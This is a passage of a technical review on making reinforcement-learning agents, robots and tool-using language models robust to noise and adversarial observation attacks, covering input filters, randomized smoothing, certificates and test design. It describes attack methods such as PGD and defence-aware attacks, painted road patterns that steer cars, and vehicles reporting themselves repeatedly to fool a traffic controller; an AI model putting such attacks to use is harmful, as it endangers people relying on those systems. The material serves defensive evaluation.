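Ordinary agents were fragile too. Rotating the frames of BankHeist by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, about the same as an attack calculated from the network (0.982). But when Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the impact was close to 1 for the adversarially trained agent and negligible for the ordinary agent. Even the smallest of these increases was about three times the change that Zhang and colleagues had trained their agents to resist.

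Other results in the paper are less favourable to ordinary training. At the strengths that had ruined ordinary agents' performance in BankHeist and Pong, most of the changes also ruined that of the adversarially trained agents. Blur was an exception, with an impact in BankHeist of 0.983 on the ordinary agent but only 0.003 on SA-DDQN. The strengths came from tests on ordinary agents, so this comparison could hardly have shown an advantage for ordinary training. Overall, the results support the claim that which agent is better depends on the type and strength of the change, which is narrower than Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary agents are more robust.

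Korkmaz's explanation is that calculated attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole image evenly. Training against such attacks may leave a policy more sensitive to brightness. The earlier example of a policy that weights each pixel by +0.01 or −0.01 shows how this could happen. Suppose that policy has equal numbers of positive and negative weights, while a second policy gives every pixel a weight of +0.002. An attack of 1/255 per pixel moves the first policy's score by 0.28, enough to overturn a lead of 0.1, but moves the second's by only 0.055. If every pixel becomes brighter by 10/255, the first policy's score stays the same because the changes cancel out, while the second's rises by 0.55.

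Korkmaz's later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measures how sensitive a policy is in each state it visits. In RoadRunner and Freeway, sensitivity varied much more from state to state in adversarially trained policies than in ordinary ones. This result fits the earlier finding, but it measures sensitivity, not lost score. No independent group appears to have repeated the brightness test.

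Protection can also be poorly matched to a disturbance of the expected type. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) points out that a perturbation budget suited to one environment or learning algorithm may be unsuitable for another. It starts from the loss of return that the designer will tolerate and calculates how large a change the policy can withstand in each state without exceeding that loss. The permitted change can differ between sensors, so a robot's designer could see which reading needs the most protection.

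### Extra computation

Robust training needs more computation, because a learned adversary has to gather its own experience and computing a penalty requires a search for harmful observations. Reward-preserving training brought the HalfCheetah agent's total to 50 million steps.

Testing can take far more computing time than training. Andam and colleagues needed 2.2 hours to train an agent with the fixed SA penalty and 2.5 hours with the learned weight. Testing one method on one robot against 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours. The total for eight methods and three robots was about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the search for good training settings. Earlier studies had used as few as 30 attackers, which takes less computation but is more likely to miss a policy's weaknesses.

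### Language models that trained with noise

A tool-using language model completes tasks by talking to a user and calling software tools, for example to look up an order or book a flight. Chen, Cai and colleagues (*Learning to Act under Noise*, 2026) trained such models with NoisyAgent, a method that adds noise to simulated users and tools. Some users were vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant details. Some tools returned errors or results that were incomplete, misleading or padded with unnecessary text. The noise made tasks harder but left them solvable.

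NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Training starts with only clean attempts at a task. When the model's success rate on noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of its rate on clean ones, the noise becomes more frequent and more severe. At most half of the attempts are ever noisy.

The method also calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy attempts does. If all eight were grouped together, every success would get an advantage of +1. Calculated separately, each clean success gets +0.58 and the noisy one gets +1.73, so the model learns more from the rarer success.

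Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. The table compares reinforcement learning without and with noise. For the two Qwen3 models, the figures are averages over six domains, such as retail, airlines and food delivery, and the baseline is GSPO.

| Model and benchmark | Clean tasks: trained without → with noise | Noisy tasks: trained without → with noise |
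|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, six domains | 28.6 → 29.9 | 22.1 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, six domains | 35.9 → 37.7 | 27.5 → 32.1 |
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6 → 29.3 | 13.3 → 20.5 |
| LongCat, τ²-Bench | 87.1 → 88.2 | 62.2 → 67.1 |

Training with noise raised every score, though the gains on clean tasks were small. LongCat still lost 30% of its VitaBench score when the tasks became noisy, compared with 53% for the version trained without noise.

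Meituan researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. The tests also used the same general kinds of noise as the training, which is the most favourable case. NoisyAgent's training tasks came from the same two benchmarks as its test tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

### Why did noise cost these models nothing?

Chen, Cai and colleagues removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time and tested Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks.

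| Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| Without noise | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 22.25 | 21.50 |

When every attempt was noisy, the model learned almost nothing, and it did worse on noisy tasks than a model that had never trained with noise. The curriculum, which gradually increased the difficulty, added only 0.75 points on clean tasks and 1.5 on noisy ones, so the clean attempts seem to have protected the model more. Behzadan and Munir's DQN agents likewise recovered only when most of their frames stayed clean. But removing the clean attempts may also have disabled the curriculum, because its schedule compares noisy attempts with clean ones.

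Recoverable errors probably helped as well. A model can retry a failed tool call or ask a vague user to explain, whereas a walking robot that falls cannot try again in that episode. But training with recoverable errors can still reduce performance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made tools fail at random while models learned to plan trips, then tested the models with working tools. A model with 3 billion parameters tolerated failure rates of up to 5% in training but did clearly worse at 10%.

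Long tasks may explain why such a small difference mattered. The example solutions the models first learned from used about nine tool calls each. If failures are independent, a 5% failure rate per call causes at least one failure in 37% of nine-call attempts, and a 10% rate does so in 61%. At the higher rate, most attempts are affected, much as they were when NoisyAgent lost its clean attempts.

Removing errors from training can also help. *CLEANER* (2026) deletes a model's own faulty tool calls from the attempts it learns from. Starting this partway through an unstable run steadied the training and improved the final result. This finding does not contradict NoisyAgent's, because the deleted errors were the model's own, but it doesn't support the idea that more exposure to errors is always better.

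Weak baselines may account for part of the gains in clean performance. An agent that already plays Pong perfectly cannot improve on clean frames, but a model that completes 21% of its delivery tasks can improve a lot. Noise makes training more varied, and other kinds of variety might have helped such a model just as much. Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent only with methods that trained on clean tasks, so they cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of variety in general. LongCat's score on τ²-Bench rose from an already high 87.1, which is some evidence against weak baselines as the explanation, but the gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance.

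## Can protection be added after training?

An engineer who cannot retrain a policy can still filter the observations it receives from its sensors. The filter works with any learning algorithm and does not change the policy's parameters. But it also alters correct observations, and a policy trained without the filter may perform badly on the altered ones.

### Common filters

| Filter | Typical setting | Helps if the disturbance | Possible harm to a healthy system |
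|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Mean of the last 3 observations | Varies from step to step | Real changes reach the policy late |
| Median | Middle value of the last 5 | Affects fewer than half of recent readings | A real jump goes unnoticed for two steps |
| Quantization | Round each number to one of 16 levels | Is small compared with the gap between levels | Fine detail disappears |
| Added noise | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 | Works only at very precise values | The noise itself causes errors |
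| Outlier clipping | Limit each number to 4 typical deviations from its recent median | Produces unusually large values | Sudden real changes look too small |
| Detector | Replace a suspicious observation with the last accepted one | Looks different from recent data | After a false alarm, the agent acts on old data |

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 2 metres per step, and its last three distance readings are 24, 22 and 20 metres. The average is 22, so the policy brakes as if the obstacle were 2 metres farther away than it is. With a median of five readings, the error is 4 metres.

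An attacker can also make errors harder to remove by averaging. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses past observations to produce perturbations correlated over time.

Clipping and detection can go wrong when a real event suddenly changes a sensor reading. A contact sensor on a spacecraft's leg reads 0 throughout the descent, so its typical deviation is also 0. Unless the filter has a minimum tolerance, it will treat the first real contact as an outlier. Schott and colleagues explain that detectors are meant to find and skip altered observations, including those from faulty sensors, in settings where the agent need not act on every observation, but a spacecraft about to land can't skip a reading and wait for a better one.

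### Seven filters on six agents

In June 2026, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön compared these filters using *RoAd-RL*, their library of attacks and defences. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks, LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land using eight observed numbers, and a highway-driving task with 25 observed numbers. They tested each of the six agents under four attack conditions (no attack, FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which alters only the most influential numbers). For each of these, they tried eight defence conditions (no defence, the six filters above, and a seventh that limits observations to between −1 and 1). They tested each of the 192 combinations for 600 episodes across five budgets from ε = 0 to 0.05.

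The score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area for the same agent with no attack or defence. An agent whose return fell in a straight line from 200 to 100 over this range would score 0.75. LunarLander penalizes crashes, so scores there can be negative. The table gives the scores under PGD.

| Agent | No defence | Average | Median | Noise | Quantization | Clipping | Detector |
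|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.426 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
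| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Averaging, which the paper calls temporal smoothing, helped most where the attack did the most harm. It raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score from 0.590 to 0.752. In the highway task, the attacks hardly affected the SAC agent, but averaging cut its score to about 0.54, a far larger drop than the attacks caused.

The paper's results do not support its abstract's description of temporal smoothing as consistently strong. Across all three attacks and six agents, averaging raised the score in six cases, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three. Only one gain exceeded 0.04. The paper's narrower statement, that averaging was the most reliable defence on LunarLander, fits the evidence better.

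The detector reduced the LunarLander DQN agent's score to about −2 under all three attacks. Since the type of attack made almost no difference, the detector probably caused most of the loss. The published table leaves out the tests that ran a defence without an attack, which would have measured this harm directly.

Two of the agents are poor tests of the filters. PPO learned LunarLander poorly, so its clean return is low, and dividing by it exaggerates every change. On the highway, PPO scored 1.000 in every case, as it would if the policy ignored its observations.

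The highway SAC agent may also be less robust than it appears, because the attacks on it were more tightly limited. Attacks on DQN and PPO could change each of the 25 numbers by up to ε, while attacks on SAC had to keep the Euclidean length of the whole change within ε. The DQN and PPO limit therefore allows a change up to five times as large by that measure.

None of these attackers took the filters into account. *RoAd-RL* calculates each attack against the unprotected policy and applies the filter afterwards, so even the filters' successes show only that a filter can help against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

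### Replacing a suspicious reading with an estimate

A false alarm does less harm if the detector replaces the reading with a good estimate instead of an old observation. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to reproduce normal sequences of a robot's observations. If any number in a new observation differs too much from the network's reconstruction, a second network, the denoiser, estimates the true observation from recent history. The policy does not change. Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser by attacking recorded observations, so they did not have to make a robot fall to collect the data.

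The experiments covered five simulated robots, each with a TD3 and a PPO policy. Without an attack, the protected policies kept 91% to 100% of their reward. The detectors correctly classified at least 95% of clean observations, which could still mean 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps. Under one attack, Hopper's PPO policy earned a reward of 271 without the defence and 2,615 with it.

In a further test, attackers who knew about the defence targeted the policy and denoiser together while trying not to set off the detector. The largest additional loss was 28%, for Ant with TD3, but in more than half of the 40 cases the reward was higher than under the uninformed attack. An informed attacker can always reuse the uninformed attack, so the searches in those cases had not found the most harmful perturbations, and 28% may understate the risk.

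### Quantizing whole observations

Quantization protects a policy when the true and altered observations round to the same value. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions for SAC agents. Bit-depth reduction rounds each number separately. Vector quantization groups observations into 100,000 to 500,000 clusters, depending on the task, and replaces each new observation with the centre of the nearest cluster.

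Luu and colleagues prove, for policies that respond smoothly to their inputs, that the loss from an attack is at most proportional to the largest value of

‖T_train(s) − T_test(ŝ)‖

Here s is the true state, ŝ is the altered one, and each T is the filter used at that stage. One way to keep this distance small is to use the same coarse rounding in training and testing. The other is to train without a filter and then add a denoiser that recovers s from ŝ. Only the second can protect a policy that is already trained, because quantized agents must be trained with the rounding, although that training includes no attacks.

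Each cell below lists three returns in order: with no attack, under a PA-AD attack by an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, and under a PA-AD attack by one who does. Undefended agents have no filter, so their cells list only two returns.

| Robot | No defence | Bit-depth reduction | Vector quantization | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,859 → −962 | 6,543 → 899 → 719 | 4,785 → 4,569 → 4,103 | 6,002 → 1,384 → −154 |
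| Hopper | 3,476 → 1,028 | 3,516 → 1,774 → 1,521 | 3,253 → 2,997 → 2,634 | 3,195 → 1,499 → 1,176 |
| Walker2d | 6,242 → 1,782 | 6,266 → 5,968 → 4,019 | 5,455 → 5,211 → 5,193 | 6,211 → 3,280 → 3,011 |

Vector quantization worked well against attackers that knew about it, but it reduced clean return by 30% on Ant, 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper. It also doubled training time on Ant. The denoiser was the only one of the three that an engineer could add to an existing policy, and it lost most of its benefit on Ant and Hopper once the attacker knew about it. A denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradients just as it uses the policy's.

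Rounding has no useful gradient, so gradient-based attackers must approximate one. Some of vector quantization's apparent robustness may come from this difficulty, and an attack that doesn't need gradients might do more harm.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses noise to guarantee some robustness to attacks. In one common version, the program makes many copies of each observation, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs the policy on all of them and takes the most common action. A small attack shifts every copy slightly, but the noise already spreads the copies widely, so how often each action is chosen changes little.

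The size of the winning margin determines how large an attack the vote can withstand. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of votes for the two most common actions, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. No change to the observation with a straight-line length below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the winning action. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 84% to 16%, R is about 0.1. With 97.7% to 2.3%, it is about 0.2. The noise filter in *RoAd-RL* uses a single noisy copy and takes no vote, so it gives no such guarantee.

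More noise does not always help. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) smooth the Q-values in *CROP* instead of counting votes. They point out that extra noise makes the Q-values change more gradually but also narrows the gap between the best two actions.

A policy trained without noise may also perform badly when noise is added. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) found that earlier agents with smoothing added only at test time earned much less reward when not under attack and gained little robustness. Its alternative for DQN, S-DQN, keeps the trained Q-network and trains a denoiser in front of it to remove the smoothing noise.

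S-DQN kept high clean scores, but its robustness depended on the attack. Sun, Gao and Weng designed a version of PGD that adds the same noise as the defence when it searches for a perturbation. With a budget of 0.05 per pixel, ordinary PGD reduced S-DQN's reward by 23.6% on average, while the new attack reduced it by 61.8%. In Freeway, the score was 34 without an attack, 32 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the new version. The corresponding scores in RoadRunner were 47,480, 17,740 and 0.

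### What does a certificate guarantee?

A *certificate* is a proven limit on the harm from any attack within a stated budget. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, which tests with particular attacks cannot establish. Wu, Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- An *action certificate*, the kind that the SA-DQN agents had, covers only the choice of action in a given state. It does not show that the action is a good one.
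- A *return certificate* guarantees that the return over an episode will not fall below a certain value.

A return certificate can hold even when some actions change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that a Pong player's actions matter much more when the ball is approaching than when it is moving away. Their certificate allows the attacker to spend most of its budget on the important moments and to adapt to what has happened so far. The attacker's total budget is

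B = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … )

where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t. If the smoothed policy reaches a given return with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within B it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a policy with σ = 0.2 wins 95% of its games. The guarantee is 74% for B = 0.2, 36% for B = 0.4 and 9% for B = 0.6.

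Kumar and colleagues estimate the returns from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. On CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed return exceeded what undefended agents earned under attack. The defended agents had also trained with the smoothing noise, so the result does not show that smoothing alone would protect an existing policy. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) also say, in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, that the training noise should match the testing noise.

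The guarantees weaken as episodes get longer, because the budget covers the whole episode. An attacker who makes a change of length c at each of T steps uses a budget of c√T, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles the budget used. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

This also makes certificates hard to compare with the per-pixel budgets in other experiments. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255, as in the earlier attacks on Atari agents, produces a perturbation of length about 0.33, for a total of 3.3 over 100 frames. The certified improvements that Wang, Moore and colleagues highlight in Freeway are for total budgets of 0.15 to 0.4. They warn that certified returns drop rapidly to zero as the budget grows.

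Measured returns are usually higher than certified ones. Wang, Moore and colleagues say this is because the certificate covers the worst possible attack and because their test attacks used up the budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps that mattered most. A large difference could mean that the certificate is pessimistic or that the attack was weak.

A certificate also applies only to the disturbances and the performance measure it was derived for. The certificates of Kumar and colleagues cover only bounded changes to the observations, not a slippery floor or a weak motor. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to disturbed actions. Most of this work limits the fall in the average return, which can hide a few disastrous episodes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial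 State Perturbations* (2026) instead sets a lower limit on exponential utility, which can give bad episodes more weight.

Finally, the certificate applies to the smoothed policy, so it no longer holds if the engineer turns the noise off to recover performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) calculates certificates for simulated robots that share a grid, but deploys the policy without smoothing. He therefore uses the certificates only to check how smoothly the policy responds, and uses attack tests to measure how robust the robots are.

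## Which approach suits which deployed system, and how should it be tested?

Robots trained in simulation and vehicles exposed to attack mainly need testing-time robustness, because their designers can usually obtain clean training data. Policies learned from old records mainly need training-time robustness, and systems that keep learning after deployment need both. Any of these systems can have a serious weakness that a single score doesn't reveal, so choosing the tests matters as much as choosing the training method.

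| System | Clean training data? | Likely cause of disturbance | Policy in use | Cost of failure | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trained in simulation | Yes | Differences between simulator and hardware | Usually frozen | Falls, broken parts, injuries | Testing-time robustness to changed physics, delay and noise |
| Vehicle with exposed sensors | Mostly | Weather, wear or an attacker | Frozen between updates | A crash | Testing-time robustness to attacks |
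| Treatment policy learned from patient records | No | Recording errors and missing information | Usually frozen | Harm to a patient | Training-time robustness |
| System that keeps learning | At the start, if at all | Any of these, and its users | Changing | A mistake that outlasts its cause | Both |

A tool-using language model trained with noise has the same needs as a simulated robot if its parameters stay fixed during deployment. If its operator keeps training it on live conversations, the last row of the table applies instead.

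### Robots trained in simulation

Designers of a simulated robot can choose which signals to disturb. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulator for robot learning, the policies of a four-legged robot and a humanoid receive noisy sensor readings. The value network, which is needed only during training, also receives the clean readings, contact forces and other quantities that the policy does not get.

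*Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) describes a physical robot prepared in this way. During training, each sensor of a simulated Unitree B1, a four-legged robot, had random noise and an offset that changed only between episodes. The simulation also included delays and pushes. The finished policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and used no cameras. On concrete, grass and loose dirt, the robot crawled through tight spaces, opened doors, dug, and pushed a battery into another robot that had lost power. These trials show that the method as a whole worked, but measuring how much the noise contributed would require a comparison with a policy trained without it.

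If engineers can measure how the hardware differs from the simulator, it makes sense to model that difference and randomize what remains uncertain, because randomization can't replace a good simulator. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a walking policy for the Unitree Go1 with randomized conditions and random pushes, but transfer to the real robot was difficult until the simulation included a neural network that reproduced the motors' behaviour.

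Delay is easy to overlook because it leaves every reading and command correct. Chen and colleagues tested it on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with disturbances adapted from the training of a real humanoid. Delaying each action by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the robot's score by about two-thirds. Delay might only make a slower task take longer, but it may cause a balancing robot to fall.

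Changes to the physics hurt performance even more than delay did, and combined disturbances hurt it most. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL, their strongest online and offline methods, on Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes an object. Under all the disturbances together, both methods fell below half their normal scores. Neither method is designed to handle delay or changes in physics, and the test was severe for the arm, whose link masses could range from 0.03 to 32 times normal.

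Designers can include delay in training. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the minimum delay from 2 to 5 time steps during training, so the humanoid could first learn the basic movements under milder conditions. The policy then ran on the physical robot without further learning.

### Robots that complete the task unsafely

A robot can complete its task and still damage itself. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated Franka robot arm to open a drawer under a constraint related to its joint limits, then tested it in fourteen conditions outside the training range. The arm opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes whether it was trained with domain randomization or with a method called SPiDR. It satisfied the joint-limit constraint in 84% of episodes with SPiDR and in 0% with domain randomization.

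SPiDR also trains in randomized conditions, but it limits the cost and adds a penalty where predictions of the next state disagree. Ordinary domain randomization maximizes reward without such a limit, so its failure is not surprising. A policy that copes with unfamiliar physics may still violate limits that were not part of its reward.

The same study tested a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The two policies with the highest returns in unfamiliar conditions stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. An engineer choosing by return alone would have picked one of them.

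### Robots guided by cameras

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms, then varied eight conditions in a simulator. At the largest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% with blurred images.

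The size of the change to the image did not reliably predict the harm. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but did more harm than the strongest change in brightness, which altered them about seven times as much. The brightness change had almost no effect, probably because the edges of the battery and its slot remained visible. A perturbation budget that limits the change to each pixel would not distinguish these cases well.

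The test measured how closely the arms followed recorded demonstrations, not whether the battery went in. An error that is small by that measure could still make the battery miss its slot, so the 0.95 may overstate how well the robot would do the job.

### Vehicles whose sensors may be attacked

A vehicle's designers can train its policy in simulation or on controlled drives, but they cannot control what other people put on the road. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey since updated to cover 86 studies, describes attacks that make a car leave its lane using patterns painted on the road or added objects. Because a crash is so harmful, performance under the worst plausible attack matters more here than a small loss of average return.

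A painted pattern, like the stickers that trigger a backdoor, changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the usual perturbation budget does not describe it well. Designers therefore need to test the physical changes an attacker could make, from several distances and in different weather. Cars often combine cameras, radar and lidar, and an attack that fools one sensor may not fool the others.

Some attacks involve no faulty sensor. Demontis and colleagues describe vehicles that cooperate to deceive a learned traffic-light controller. The vehicles report themselves more than once, which makes their queue look longer and shortens their journeys. Each report may look normal, so a limit on sensor error would not catch this. The controller needs a way to check that each reported vehicle exists.

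Researchers have not tried most of the published attacks on actual cars, although a survey by Demontis and colleagues names Waymo and Tesla as companies that use reinforcement learning in their vehicles. Many studies leave out sensor noise, delays and weather, which could weaken an attack or make the policy easier to fool. Demontis and colleagues found only one defence designed specifically for driving.

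A car's policy can be vulnerable to poisoning even if it doesn't change while the car drives. Manufacturers may update the policy periodically, and if an update uses data from cars on the road, an attacker can try to influence the next version through that data. In that case, training-time robustness matters at each update.

### Policies learned from patient records

A hospital cannot let a program try treatments at random, so a treatment policy would normally learn offline from records of past care. Those records usually contain errors. Suppose a nurse measures low blood pressure, gives a drug to raise it, and enters the measurement an hour later. In the record, the drug comes before the low reading, so a learner may infer that the drug lowers blood pressure.

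Methods that limit the influence of unusual records would not correct this error if most entries had the same delay. Missing information causes a similar problem. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the record does not say how ill they looked, the drug will seem to cause the deaths that follow it.

Testing is also harder than in the offline experiments described earlier. Yang, Zhong and colleagues could train on corrupted data and then run the policy in a clean simulator. A hospital has no such simulator of its patients, and if it estimates the policy's return from old records, the same errors that distorted training may distort the estimate.

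Developers can still look for warning signs. Experts can check a sample of records against the original measurements, as Zhu and Kang checked labels for language models. Developers can also add known errors, such as shifted times, and retrain. If a few added errors change many of the recommended treatments, the original errors may have had a similar effect. Finally, developers can compare the policy with one that copies the doctors' decisions. In experiments by Xu, Yang and colleagues, copying the recorded actions beat one robust method when the rewards were corrupted.

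Those experiments used simulated robots, so the rankings of the methods may not hold for patients. Until a trial provides better evidence, it would be safer for the policy to advise a doctor than to choose treatments itself.

### Systems that keep learning in use

A system that learns during use can adapt to a disturbance or get worse because of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested this with vision-language-action models in simulation. They moved a trained model to new tasks with rotated camera images and noisy actions, then let it practise. With RIPT-VLA, an ordinary online method that rewards only success, performance fell as the model practised more. With their method, RobustVLA, the success rate was 8% higher for opening a drawer and 16% higher for placing a bowl than without practice.

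RobustVLA adds two penalties to PPO's loss:

loss = PPO loss + α × sensitivity penalty + β × update penalty

The sensitivity penalty is the average of

min(‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖², G)

This measures how sharply the probability of an action changes when the observation s changes slightly. The limit G stops a few extreme values from dominating training. The update penalty is the average of

‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖²

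where μ is the policy's mean action before or after an update. Unlike SA-DQN's penalty, this one compares the responses of two successive policies to the same observation, which discourages sudden changes in behaviour.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive the penalties from a limit on how far the policy's return can fall below an expert's. The limit is proportional to

H L^H × (initial error + Σ δᵢ + λε + σ√d)

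H is the number of steps in an episode, and L is how much a small difference can grow in one step. Each δᵢ is the size of one policy update, λ is the policy's sensitivity, and ε is the size of the observation error. The last term represents noise of standard deviation σ in d action values.

The limit is too loose to predict actual returns. If differences grow by 10% a step, L^H is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. The limit also counts every update as a possible loss, even those that improve the policy. Like the SA-MDP's limit on damage, it is more useful as a guide to what training should penalize.

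The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The first column averages over five changes to the images, such as shifting or covering part of them, and the second averages over three levels of action noise. OpenVLA-OFT learned only by imitating demonstrations.

| Method | Altered images | Noisy actions | Rotated images and noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6% | 53.5% | 69.5% |
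| RIPT-VLA | 80.8% | 50.5% | 78.2% |
| RobustVLA, no curriculum | 82.5% | 54.8% | 78.7% |
| RobustVLA, with curriculum | 82.2% | 54.7% | 82.1% |

The gains were modest. The curriculum, which raises the noise when the model succeeds often and lowers it when it fails, helped only with the combined disturbance. Under the strongest action noise, no method succeeded in more than 23% of attempts.

The learning algorithm also affects how long corrupted data do harm. PPO learns from recent experience, so a false reward can change the policy immediately but soon leaves the training data. DQN and SAC keep past experience in a replay buffer, where a false reward can stay much longer.

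One safeguard is to separate learning from control. The deployed policy stays frozen while a copy learns, and the copy replaces it only after passing a fixed set of tests. The operator keeps the old version in case the new one fails. This slows adaptation but prevents an hour of bad sensor data from immediately changing how a machine behaves.

### Fill all four combinations

A useful test trains agents with and without disturbance, then runs both with and without disturbance:

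| | Clean test | Disturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean training** | A | B |
| **Disturbed training** | C | D |

The benefit of disturbed training is D − B, and its price is A − C. If both are positive, disturbed training gives a higher average return when the share of disturbed episodes is greater than

(A − C) ÷ [(A − C) + (D − B)]

For the left-or-right agent trained with 30% error, this gives the five-sixths found earlier.

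The same calculation works for other kinds of protection. In the HalfCheetah experiments by Andam and colleagues, adding the SA penalty to WocaR-RL lowered clean return by 880 points and raised return under the worst attack by 4,486, so the penalty is worthwhile if attacks occur in more than about 16% of episodes. If a failure would also injure someone or destroy the robot, the penalty could be worthwhile even if attacks were much rarer.

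Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, filled all four cells for agents that balance a pole on a cart. She trained PPO and RAP, a method that uses several adversaries, at different noise levels and tested each agent at every level. As in the pole-balancing experiments described earlier, training with observation noise hurt performance, here reducing returns to nearly zero. Training with action noise brought no general improvement.

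Only training with random forces on the pole showed any sign of a benefit, but the best agents had still trained without them. Extending PPO's training from 1 million to 2 million steps made its results worse. If Glossop had compared noise-trained agents only with one another, she could have found the best noise level but missed that training without noise was better.

False rewards need a different test because they usually cannot change what a frozen policy does. Chen and colleagues therefore corrupt or delay rewards during training and test the resulting policy under normal conditions. Developers without clean training data cannot fill in the top row, and should not present the bottom row as evidence that disturbed training helped.

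### Percentages can mislead

The share of return that an agent keeps under attack does not measure how well it performs without an attack. In *RoAd-RL*, the PPO agent for LunarLander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 on this measure under the three attacks, where 1 means no loss, but the paper warns that this is not genuine robustness. PPO's best average reward in training was only 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and a small disturbance sometimes increased the return of its poor policy by chance.

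If those training rewards were the clean returns, PPO would earn about 175 under PGD and DQN about 232, even though PPO has the higher score (1.43 against 0.85). Ratios become meaningless when returns are negative. An agent that improves from −20 to −10 gets a ratio of 0.5, as if it had lost half its return.

Comparing good agents by the percentage of return they keep under attack can also rank them wrongly. On HalfCheetah, the return of Andam and colleagues' RADIAL agent fell from 4,054 to 4,028 under its worst attack, so it kept 99%. Their agent with a learned SA penalty fell from 4,983 to 4,802 and kept 96%, but earned 774 points more under attack than the RADIAL agent.

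Absolute scores can mislead too. Glossop averaged each run's score over the steps it lasted. Under strong, sustained disturbances, SAC sometimes scored higher than the other methods because it failed quickly, so its average included fewer low-scoring steps. Reporting the length of each run would have made this clear.

An average score can hide rare disasters. If 95 of 100 runs score 100 points and five score −500, the average is still 70. The software in *RoAd-RL* can also report the average of the worst runs, which would be −500 for the worst 5%. For a car, collisions and traffic violations are more informative than either average.

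### Train attacks against the policy being tested

An attack designed for another policy may miss the weaknesses of the deployed one. Andam and colleagues trained separate attackers for each agent they tested, using three families of attack: robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

The table shows each agent's return under the three families. RaC-Mono is a training method designed to keep the worst-case return from falling between updates.

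| Agent | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 401 | −89 | 51 |
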